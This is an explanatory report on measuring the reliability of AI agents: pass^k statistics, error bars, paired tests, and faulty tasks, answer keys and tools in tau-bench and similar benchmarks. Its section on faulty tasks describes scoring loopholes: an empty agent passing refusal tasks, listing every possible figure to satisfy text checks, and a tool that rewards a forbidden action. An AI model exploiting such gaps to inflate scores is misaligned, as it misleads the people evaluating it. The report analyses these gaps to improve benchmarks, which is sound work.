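|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% | 0.87 |
| | GPT-5 | 65% | 54% | 0.83 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% | 0.78 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 47% | 31% | 0.66 |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 0.87 |
| | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 0.79 |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 0.70 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 43.5% | 29.2% | 0.67 |
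| | Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 41.9% | 29.2% | 0.70 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) | 31.6% | 14.4% | 0.46 |
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | about 31% | 28.9% | about 0.93 |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 27.8% | 19.6% | 0.70 |

The percentages are not comparable between benchmarks, because the tasks differ in difficulty and each benchmark defines a pass differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest ratio in the table on one set of tasks and one of the highest on another, so the ratio depends on the tasks as well as the model.

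### What the ratio leaves out

The last column gives the chance that an agent would pass a task twice more after passing it once. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio as its measure of robustness. The study translated τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks into Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese, and ran each task three times with GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5.

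In English, pass^1 averaged 0.62 and the ratio of pass^3 to pass^1 averaged 0.66. When Nguyen and colleagues translated the conversation, tools, policies and database, pass^1 fell to 0.51, but the ratio fell only to 0.62. Multiplying each pair of averages gives a rough estimate of pass^3, which fell from about 0.41 to 0.32. Most of that decline comes from the lower pass^1, which the ratio does not measure.

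The models also rank differently by ratio than by pass^1. With everything translated, Kimi K2.5 had the highest pass^1 (0.61) but the lowest ratio (0.59). Qwen3-235B had the highest ratio (0.63), although it had by far the lowest success rate in English and solved only a quarter of the translated retail trials. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a high ratio means an agent consistently solves the tasks it can solve, however few they are.

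An agent that always solves five tasks out of 100 and never solves the others has a pass^3-to-pass^1 ratio of 1. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each of the 100 has a ratio of 0.81, even though its pass^3 is 73% and the first agent's is 5%. The ratio can also fall when an agent improves. Suppose an agent always solves 50 tasks out of 100 and never solves the others, and after an update it also solves another 20 half the time. Its pass^1 rises from 50% to 60% and its pass^3 from 50% to 52.5%, but the ratio drops from 1 to 0.875.

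For these reasons, the ratio is useful only when reported with pass^1 or pass^3. On CAR-bench, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both have a ratio of 0.80, but their pass^3 scores are 37% and 47%.

SEATauBench is the closest of these studies to the current τ-bench family, but none of its three models is at the current frontier, and it runs only three trials. The Princeton study uses newer models and five runs, but only on 26 tasks from the original airline domain. Neither reports pass^4 for a current frontier model on τ²-bench or τ³-bench. When a developer reports only pass^1, the bounds from the previous section still apply, so a model with an 80% success rate could have a pass^4 anywhere from 41% to 80%.

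### Tasks solved always, sometimes or never

An average success rate doesn't show how many tasks an agent solves always, sometimes or never. With three trials per task, pass^3 is the share it always solves, pass@3 minus pass^3 is the share it sometimes solves, and 1 minus pass@3 is the share it never solves.

| Agent and test | Always | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CAR-bench disambiguation | 36% | 32% | 32% |
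| GLM-5.3-Flash, DMAIC-Bench | 19.6% | 17.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, DMAIC-Bench | 28.9% | 4.1% | 67.0% |

GLM-5.3-Flash solved 36 of the 97 tasks at least once, compared with 32 for GPT-6 Astra, but it solved only 19 every time, compared with Astra's 28. A developer could improve GLM-5.3-Flash a good deal just by making it more consistent. Astra had mixed results on only four tasks, so solving those every time would raise its pass^3 from 28.9% to just 33%.

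The pass^1 and pass^3 scores published for SWE Atlas bound the share of tasks with mixed results, meaning those an agent solved in one or two of its three trials. That share must be between 1.5 and 3 times the gap between the two scores. For GPT-5.4 in Codex, between 21% and 43% of tasks had mixed results, and pass@3 is 1.7 to 2.5 times pass^3. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, pass@3 is at least 2.8 times pass^3. A two- to threefold fall from pass@3 to pass^3 is therefore plausible for the leading agents, but some weaker ones must fall further, such as MiniMax M2.5, whose pass@3 is at least 3.3 times its pass^3.

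Removing the randomness from a model's choice of words doesn't always help it succeed on every repeat. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for three smaller computer-use models and kept server load from affecting the calculations. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but it fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three still scored lower on pass^3 than on pass^1.

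Vague instructions were another cause. When a task had several reasonable interpretations and the scoring accepted only one, an agent could pass or fail depending on which one it chose on a given run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the scoring code to rewrite the instructions so that they stated the requirements explicitly. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, the same as its original pass^1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 61.2% to 67.3%, and Kimi 2.5 only from 35.7% to 38.2%. The rewritten tasks were probably easier as well as clearer, since pass^1 also rose for all three models. Real users don't base their requests on scoring code, so an agent in real use would have to ask for the missing details.

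### The same wrong decision, over and over

Many of the tasks that agents never solve in DMAIC-Bench require switching to another analysis after a check fails. On the 18 tasks that required this switch, pass^3 was 0 for 11 of the 13 models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest, at 11%, or two tasks. Eight models failed all 54 of their attempts. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because an agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 54 only about once in 200 million times.

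The agents also failed in the same way. In a typical task of this kind, the agent uses a control chart to check whether a manufacturing process is stable. If it is, the agent can calculate a capability index, which measures how comfortably the process stays within its specifications. If it isn't, the index is meaningless, and the agent should investigate the instability instead. In 216 of the 234 first attempts at these tasks, the agent calculated the index after the chart had shown that the process was unstable. The agent followed the correct procedure to the end in only six attempts.

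Peng and colleagues looked at 272 decisions where the agent had reported the right value for the relevant check and should have stopped or switched. In 201 of them, it took the wrong route anyway.

One of the stopping tasks concerns a production line where inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye. The agent first measures how well the inspectors' judgements agree with an answer key. The score must be at least 0.60, but it is 0.46. The company rewrites its inspection criteria and repeats the study, but the score only rises to 0.55. The project should end there, because the rejection records can't be trusted. All 13 models calculated both scores correctly but still went on to analyse the rejection records. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the new criteria had not established a reliable measurement system, then ran four more analyses that depended on one.

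To test whether the models continued only because they thought they had to finish, Peng and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions saying that a justified early stop would count as a complete project. On first attempts across all 97 tasks, the share of stop-or-switch decisions that Astra got right rose from 23% to 79%. However, its accuracy when it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%, as it began stopping in some of those cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at 23% on stop-or-switch decisions. In a follow-up with 32 tasks and three attempts at each, stating the statistical rule itself in the instructions raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 19% to 44%. The models' repeated failures therefore came partly from how they understood the assignment, and more attempts with the same instructions would probably not have fixed them.

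In the follow-up, Astra's decisions differed between attempts at the same task on 4% of tasks with the original instructions and on 12% with permission to stop. Astra became less consistent as it got better at stopping, because it now sometimes got right some decisions that it had always got wrong. A measure of consistency alone would have shown this improvement as a decline.

The scores may overstate how much some of the failures matter. The automatic scorer fails an attempt for running a forbidden analysis, even if the final report includes a warning not to rely on that analysis. Human experts reviewed a sample of 32 such failures from 11 of the models and found that 17 of the reports contained a forbidden conclusion or recommended an invalid action. The other 15 either withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

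## How certain is a reported pass^k figure?

Suppose an agent attempts each of the 50 airline tasks once and passes 30 of them. Its success rate is 60%, but a second run, or a different set of 50 tasks, would probably give another number. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this difference. For a success rate m on M tasks run once each, it is:

standard error = √(m × (1 − m) / M)

With m = 0.6 and M = 50, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of m, which here gives a range from 46% to 74%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of such experiments.

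### Choice of tasks and chance within trials

The 6.9 points come from two sources. The benchmark's designers could have written easier or harder tasks, and the agent could have passed or failed some tasks by luck. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two for a test with n trials per task:

(standard error)² = (variance between tasks + chance variance within a task / n) / M

Increasing the number of trials, n, reduces only the chance part, while adding tasks reduces both parts. The table applies the formula to the airline example, assuming that the two variances are equal, as they roughly were in GPT-4o's retail results. All errors are in percentage points.

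| Trials per task | Standard error for airline tasks of this kind | Standard error for these 50 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 4.9 | 0 |

Running every task 16 times lowers the middle column only from 6.9 to 5.0. Running 200 different tasks once each would lower it to 3.5 with a quarter as many trials. Larger benchmarks can therefore have much narrower margins. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use with 1,000 tasks, gives a 95% margin of 2.5 points either side of a score of 78.2%, compared with 13.6 points in the airline example.

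Which column applies depends on the question. The right-hand column applies to whether a developer's score would come out the same in a second run of the same tasks. The middle column applies to how the agent would do on a company's other airline requests, and even that may be too optimistic, because it treats the 50 tasks as a random sample of a larger population, whereas benchmark designers choose their tasks deliberately. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

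A common mistake is to treat 50 tasks with four trials each as 200 independent tasks. This gives a standard error of 3.5 points, which is too small for the middle column and too large for the right-hand one. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each, the correct standard error for new tasks was 7.3 points, but pooling all the trials gave 2.5. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend intervals based on the pooled formula in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, although a formula later in the paper correctly separates the two sources of variation.

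### Ten trials of one task

Pass^k is much noisier than the success rate on a single task. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, so its true pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 0.168. A tester runs ten trials and uses the unbiased formula, which counts the groups of eight trials that contain only successes.

| Successes in 10 trials | Chance of this result | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
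| 10 | 10.7% | 1 |
| 9 | 26.8% | 0.2 |
| 8 | 30.2% | 0.022 |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0 |
| Average over many experiments | | 0.168 |

The estimates average to the true value, but only one of the possible estimates is close to it. In 62% of experiments the estimate is 0.022 or lower, and in 11% it is 1. The standard deviation is 0.30, nearly twice the true value.

*AgentWorld* uses the example in the third row to conclude that there is "only a 2.2% chance" of eight satisfied users in a row. This is a misreading, because the 2.2% describes these ten trials, not the agent's real chance of success. If the agent's true success rate is the observed 80%, its chance of eight straight successes is 16.8%. The true rate could also be quite different. A Wilson interval, a standard interval for success rates that works with few trials, runs from 49% to 94% for 8 successes in 10. Raising both ends to the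 eighth power gives a pass^8 between 0.3% and 63%, so ten trials give very little information about the agent's reliability on this task. *AgentWorld* gives a Wilson interval elsewhere, for a rate based on 3 successes in 8, but not for the 2.2%.

Pass^k figures are still uncertain with 16 trials per task. In *AgentWorld*'s experiment, a customer-support agent checked refund eligibility for simulated customers with different personalities, and its pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. Those values correspond to 14 and 15 successes in 16 trials, so the entire range comes from a difference of one conversation.

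An agent can also get a perfect record by luck. One with a true success rate of 74% would pass all ten trials about 5% of the time and get an estimated pass^8 of 100%, when its true pass^8 is 9%. The usual way to estimate a standard error makes this worse, because it puts the observed success rate into the variance formula. As Milletarì and Kundu note, this gives a standard error of zero for any task that the agent always passed or always failed.

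The unbiased formula is still suitable for a benchmark because its errors on individual tasks go in both directions and largely cancel over many tasks. On 50 tasks that all have an 80% success rate, the chance error in the average pass^8 would be 4.2 points. The plug-in estimate would average 0.287 instead of the true 0.168, and averaging over more tasks would not remove that error.

For individual tasks, a good alternative is to use Bayesian methods, which start from an assumption about which success rates are plausible and update it with the results. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) proposes replacing pass@k with estimates of the underlying success rate and credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of the intervals above. If every success rate is equally plausible at the start, 8 successes in 10 trials give an expected pass^8 of 17%. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples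 with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) learns the starting assumption from the other tasks in the test, which helps when each task has only a few trials. The method was developed for pass@k, but the same idea works for pass^k. The drawback is that the estimate for each task depends partly on the starting assumption.

### Measured variation between runs

The largest measurement of run-to-run variation in these studies comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which tested coding agents. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The standard deviation of each combination's overall score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the gap between its best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. A developer who ran the test once could therefore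 report an improvement of two or three points that was due only to chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. For example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at that setting began with the same 93 tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time), then differed slightly in the wording of their reasoning. In one run the model searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

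Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

Those numbers are for 500 tasks. If agents were equally inconsistent on each of the 50 airline tasks, the standard deviation between runs would be √10 times as large, or about 4.7 points, which is close to the 4.9 points in the first table. Detecting a two-point improvement would then take about 90 runs of each agent, compared with 15 for five points and 4 for ten. Even then, the runs would show only that one agent is better on those 50 tasks.

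Mustahsan and colleagues measured the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation that comes from differences between tasks. It was 53% for GPT-4o's original retail results. They ran most of their agents 64 times per question on GAIA and on 50 questions sampled from FRAMES, which tests whether an agent can find and combine facts from several documents. The share ranged from 30% to 77% on GAIA and from 50% to 71% on FRAMES. It was lowest for GPT-4o with web search on GAIA's hardest questions, where the agent averaged 6.6% accuracy and chance accounted for the other 70% of the variation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) similarly attributes about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts to differences between repeated runs and the rest to the agent's configuration.

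An agent that passed every task 95% of the time would be more reliable than almost any agent in these studies, but its intraclass correlation would be 0 because its pass rate wouldn't vary between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore go too far in advising developers to trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises.

### How many trials to run

Running each task only k times (n = k) gives an unbiased estimate but wastes information. When k is 4, for example, a task with three successes counts the same as a task with none. The next table shows the chance error, in percentage points, for a test of 50 tasks and an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task. It leaves out the error from the choice of tasks.

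| Trials per task | pass^1 (true value 80%) | pass^4 (true value 41%) | pass^8 (true value 17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 7.0 | not available |
| 8 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Doubling the trials from four to eight cuts the error in pass^1 by 29% and the error in pass^4 by 36%. Running twice as many trials as the largest k is therefore a reasonable minimum, at least for agents that succeed most of the time. An error of 5.3 points also matters more for a pass^8 of 17%, where it is almost a third of the value, than for a pass^1 of 80%.

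Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 trials for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. They chose these numbers because the intraclass correlation stabilizes by then, so these trial counts don't guarantee any particular precision for pass^k. Their recommendation still suggests that a single run per task, which Bjarnason and colleagues describe as standard practice, is too little to show how an agent behaves on individual tasks.

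When the total number of trials is fixed, testing more tasks means running fewer trials of each. For pass^1, more tasks are always better, because the chance part of the error depends only on the total number of trials. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of 400 trials where the variance between tasks is five times the chance variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Estimating pass^k still requires at least k trials of each task. Once a tester has used all 50 airline tasks, only extra trials can make the score more precise.

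### Resampling by task

The formulas above are awkward for a benchmark with several domains or uneven numbers of trials, so many researchers use the *bootstrap* instead. A program draws 50 tasks at random, with replacement, from the original 50, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the trials of each task together, calculates pass^k for the new set, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

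Resampling has to keep each task's trials together, because drawing trials individually would repeat the pooling mistake of counting four attempts at one task as evidence about four tasks. *CatchBench* (2026), which studies when an agent's failure can be caught, resamples its τ-bench results by task within each domain and keeps all four models' results on each task together.

The intervals are often wide enough to change the conclusion. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reports how much an agent's average success over three trials fell when its users' personas changed. GPT-5.4's success fell by 10.0 points in the airline domain, but the interval runs from a rise of 7.2 points to a fall of 27.8. The intervals for retail and banking also include zero. Of the four domains, only telecom shows a fall that is clearly more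 than chance, at 25.3 points with an interval from 12.3 to 38.9.

The bootstrap also works when each task has only one trial. The interval then includes both sources of error, but the data can't separate them or show how much the score would change on a rerun of the same tasks. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of agents that tune machine-learning settings, warns against using the intervals for its single-run agents as estimates of variation between runs.

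### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Two models that attempt the same tasks should be compared task by task. Much of the error in each score comes from how hard the chosen tasks happen to be, and a hard set lowers both scores. Comparing the models' separate confidence intervals ignores this shared error and can hide a real difference.

Milletarì and Kundu compare the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training. On 98 retail tasks, its success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, with standard errors of 4.1 and 4.2 points. If those scores came from unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the 3.9-point gain would be 5.9 points, and the gain could easily be luck. They report a paired standard error of 0.8 points. That figure appears to include only chance within trials, since calculating this variation from the other published numbers gives almost exactly the same amount. The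 result is therefore good evidence that the model improved on those 98 tasks, but the margin of error for retail tasks in general should be wider.

The bootstrap can also preserve the pairing by resampling the per-task differences between two agents. *Mid-Harness* (2026) does this for 98 terminal tasks with three runs each. Its method, which adds a layer between model and harness, had the higher success rate with all six models tested, but four of the six intervals included zero.

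For pass^k, the study of computer-use agents by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues provides a useful example of two paired tests. *McNemar's test* sorts tasks into those that the agent solved in every run and those that it did not. If b tasks became reliable after a change and c tasks became unreliable, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Tasks whose status stayed the same don't affect the statistic, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. After the cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a net loss of 20 reliable tasks, which was significant, and GPT-5 had a net loss of 10, which was not. Under the formula, GPT-5's result could only fall short of significance if at least 28 tasks changed status. If only ten tasks had changed, all of them losses, the same net loss would have been strong evidence of a decline.

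On a set of 50 tasks, the number of changes may be too small for this formula. If five tasks become reliable and none become unreliable, the statistic is 5, which is significant at the 5% level. Yet if changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. The version of the test that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend subtracts 1 from the size of the difference before squaring it, which gives 3.2, a result that is not significant.

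McNemar's test also ignores partial progress, such as a rise from one success in three attempts to two. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* uses the change in the number of successes on each task and gives larger changes more weight. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues clarified the instructions, Kimi 2.5's net gain of nine reliably solved tasks was not significant on McNemar's test, but its average gain of 0.14 successes per task, out of three attempts, was significant on the Wilcoxon test. The model succeeded more often, but there was no clear evidence that it solved more tasks on all three attempts.

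Both tests need the results for each task, so a reader who has only two headline scores can't use them.

### Errors that more trials don't reveal

All these intervals assume that the agent's software stays the same. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline domain with 23 models. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each benchmark's ranking would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of complete systems (a model together with its agent software) scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because different models do better with different software. Where this was the main problem, adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the score by less than 0.1.

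The choice of agent design can affect a score by more than the sampling error. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tried the four designs that come with τ-bench and found that the same model's average score changed by up to 0.267. That is about the full width of the 95% interval for 50 tasks run once, and repeated trials with a single design would not reveal this difference.

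## Do faulty tasks and answer keys distort the score?

More trials can't correct a faulty task or answer key, because the same fault affects every trial. These faults can raise or lower a score. If an agent can pass a task by doing nothing, the task adds as much to pass^8 as to pass^1, which sets a floor on the score at every value of k. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that follows the policy fails every time, which caps its score at every value of k. The original airline domain has both problems.

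### Passing by doing nothing

Some airline tasks test whether the agent refuses a request that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In these tasks the correct final database is the same as the starting one, so if the answer key requires no particular text either, an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

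An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its pass^k is 38% for any k. GPT-4o's airline results in the τ-bench repository are higher than that at k = 1 (42%) but lower at k = 2 (27%) and k = 4 (20%).

GPT-4o can score below the floor because it can fail these 19 tasks by making a change that isn't in the key. Even if its entire pass^4 score came from these tasks, its chance of passing a given one four times in a row would average only 53%. The tasks therefore do test agents that act, because the airline tools will carry out many forbidden changes.

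The 19 tasks that require neither a database change nor a figure for the customer can still make a weak agent look reliable. Suppose an agent always passes those tasks by leaving the database alone and succeeds half the time on each of the other 31. Its pass^1 is 69% and its pass^4 is 42%, but its pass^4 on the other 31 tasks is only 6%.

Zhu and colleagues created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such problems. It checks for *task validity*, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The airline tasks fail this condition because the empty agent passes them even though it can't look up a reservation or interpret a ticket rule. The checklist also covers *outcome validity*, which means that a pass indicates success. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found task validity problems in seven and outcome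 validity problems in seven.

The checklist also warns against text checks that an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. The literal text match in τ-bench has this weakness. An agent could satisfy the text check on the Mei Davis task by sending her every price and price difference in the shop, as long as 54.04 and 41.64 were among them. It would still have to return the bottle to pass the task, so the trick is most useful on tasks that require no database change.

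Grading by text match can also pass a reply that has the right figures but the wrong conclusion. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, describe a task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, in which the agent has to tell each manager what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. They submitted replies with the right totals but the opposite budget decisions and got full marks.

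### Errors in the answer keys

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed review of τ-bench's answer keys in *SABER*, a paper from Amazon. They checked every task by hand and estimated that errors limited scores to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail, putting roughly 15 airline tasks and nine retail tasks out of reach. τ²-bench reused both domains without fixing these errors.

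In one retail task, the answer key calls for exchanging an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different version and the customer wants the cheapest one. In an airline task, the key calls for a $150 certificate for a delay. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wants to do neither, so an agent that correctly withholds the certificate fails the task.

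A single wrong entry like this can decide the result of a task. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of database changes in each trajectory with the number in a reference solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the airline domain, each extra or missing change cut the odds of passing by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. The difference is partly because the scoring compares only the final databases.

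The number of corrections overstates how much the errors distort the score. Cuadron and colleagues list 24 corrections for the airline domain and 18 for retail, but at least seven of the retail corrections shouldn't affect a score based on the final database. They only allow the same changes in a different order, or replace or remove a lookup or calculation.

Other keys are incomplete. In one airline booking, the original key required a reservation with no checked bags, although the policy also allowed three free checked bags. An agent that chose each option half the time would have a success rate of 50% and a pass^4 of 6% without ever making a mistake. An incomplete key can therefore make a competent agent look inconsistent, whereas a completely wrong key lowers pass^1 and pass^4 by the same proportion.

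Vague instructions have a similar effect. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions gave too little detail. Some mention "the credit card" when the customer has two on file. Yao and colleagues had tried to remove such gaps, so either they missed many cases or Cuadron and colleagues applied a stricter standard.

At least one of the corrections is open to dispute. In that task, a customer claims that someone approved a cancellation by phone. In the original key, the agent looks up the reservation but doesn't cancel it. The corrected key adds the cancellation. But the lookup confirms only that the booking exists, and an agent that refused to rely on the customer's word would now fail.

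The corrections probably don't lower the do-nothing floor much either. Four of them add a change to an airline answer key that had none, but at least three others remove a key's only change, as with the certificate.

### Scores before and after correction

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original tasks and on their corrected version, *τ-Bench Verified*. Each score is an average of three runs.

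| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 gains 33.6 points in the airline domain and moves from last place to first. Qwen3 gains only 9.2 points, so readers can't convert old scores to new ones by adding a fixed amount. GPT-5's gain is also larger than the 30 points that an estimated ceiling of 70% could explain. Some of it probably came from the clearer instructions, which make tasks easier as well as fairer.

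The corrections also change how useful the paper's own method, SABER, appears. In SABER, a second model reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm each change before the agent makes it. This raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 5.0 points from SABER on the original retail tasks but lost 1.3 on the corrected ones. These two results contradict Cuadron and colleagues' claim that the gains are consistently larger on the corrected tasks.

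A tester can separate the effect of a wrong answer key from that of a vague instruction by rescoring existing responses. Xiao and Cai did this in their audit of nine benchmarks that test written rules; τ-bench was not included. In a set of tax problems, the reference program omitted an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. Restoring it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, and Xiao and Cai could regrade the old responses without running the models again. In another benchmark, the scorer deleted decimal points, turning $259,487.13 into 25,948,713. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. The same approach would work for stored τ-bench trajectories if only the key had changed, but a reworded instruction requires a new conversation.

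Princeton HAL's researchers removed 24 faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them, which left 26. The *Benchmark* page for this subset gives the reasons. Some answer keys had the wrong data type or passenger details, and some contradicted the policy, for example by cancelling a flight the agent wasn't allowed to cancel. Other tasks were ambiguous, or were impossible because they involved past dates. The page links to SABER, which corrects the same number of airline tasks, so the two lists probably overlap heavily.

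Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original domain gives results on all 50 tasks, and a separate page gives results on the subset. Each page lists 13 agents. Their average accuracy is 44% on the full set, with a high of 58.8%, and 62% on the subset, with a high of 83.1%. If the agents are the same on both pages, they passed about 25% of their attempts at the tasks left out of the subset. Some of those passes may have come from agents breaking the policy in the same way the answer key does.

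Outcome consistency barely changes. On the all-or-nothing reading of the dashboard's scores, all five runs agreed on an average of 52% of the tasks in both versions. Faulty tasks don't explain most of the inconsistency on this test, because the agents still had mixed results on nearly half of the tasks that Princeton considered sound.

Sierra kept all 50 airline tasks when it made corrections for τ³-bench, so readers can't tell from the number of tasks which version a score comes from. A 65% airline score on the original tasks would be close to the ceiling Cuadron and colleagues estimated, but on properly corrected tasks it would mean the agent failed about a third of the time.

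### Faults in the tools

Even with a correct answer key, the score can be wrong if the tools don't work as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, turned tool descriptions into conditions that a program can check, then ran the tools to see whether they met those conditions. They tested 19 tools that change the database in τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom domains and confirmed defects in two.

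One telecom tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, it checks whether the line is active, but the developers had commented out this check in the code. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool for a suspended line, it added 40 GB, created an $80 bill and reported success. The description would lead an agent to treat the tool as self-enforcing, but the tool is permissive for this rule.

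The other defect is in the airline's cancellation tool, which doesn't make the cancelled seats available again. The code records this in a log message that the agent never sees.

Neither defect affects the benchmark's reference solutions. Of the full set of 2,285 telecom tasks, 1,120 have solutions that add data, but none adds it while the line is suspended. To test that case, Bellibatlu and colleagues modified all 1,120 solutions to suspend the line, add the data and then reactivate the line. Every modified solution received full marks with the original tool and failed after they repaired it.

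The test shows that the benchmark can reward an agent for a forbidden action, but not that any agent has taken that action. A model would have to suspend the line first or find it already suspended, and the usual test includes only 114 of the 2,285 tasks. In similar tests in the airline domain, modifying the solutions didn't change any scores, because the extra booking caused a failure whether or not the seats became available again.

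On September 12, 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues rechecked the disabled telecom check in the current code and then reported the defects to the developers. The corrections in τ³-bench had apparently not fixed that check. More defects may remain, since their program missed most of the faults they planted to test it and couldn't evaluate 96 of its 180 checks on τ²-bench.

τ²-bench scores the resulting state, so it avoids a more serious error found in MedAgentBench, a test with simulated patient records. Its tool returns a message saying a change was saved when nothing was, and the scorer counts that message as evidence of success. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own data-collection benchmark, where the original scorer gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987. They confirmed that τ-bench, by contrast, scores actual outcomes.

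### When removing a task makes the test easier

Removing disputed tasks can also remove hard ones. A complicated combination of fare rules is hard for both the person writing the answer key and the agent, so answer keys may be wrong most often on the tasks where agents also make real mistakes. If reviewers drop all of those tasks, scores will rise even if some of the failures were the agents' fault.

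Princeton's results are consistent with this concern. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge whether agents had broken specified constraints, such as a ban on unauthorized actions. Based on the dashboard averages, agents broke constraints in about 14% of cases on the 26 retained tasks and 25% on the 24 excluded ones. The averages can't show whether the excluded tasks involved harder policy decisions or their ambiguous instructions led agents into violations.

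How reviewers choose tasks to inspect can also bias the result. Yao and colleagues, for example, started with the retail tasks that every model failed. This approach finds answer keys that reject correct behaviour but misses those that accept incorrect behaviour, because agents pass those tasks. Repeating the process would raise scores even if both types of error were equally common at the start.

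Automated audits make it easy to remove many tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 20.6% of the tasks that tested agents or tool use. Removing flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work in a computer terminal, and changed the models' rankings.

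Some of those flags were wrong. Wang and colleagues tested their system, using an earlier model, against known errors in three benchmarks, and only 41% to 58% of its findings closely matched a known error. The real accuracy is probably higher, because the lists of known errors were incomplete. A manual review of 11 findings missing from one of the lists confirmed 73% under the strict standard. Even at that rate, removing every flagged task would discard many sound ones.

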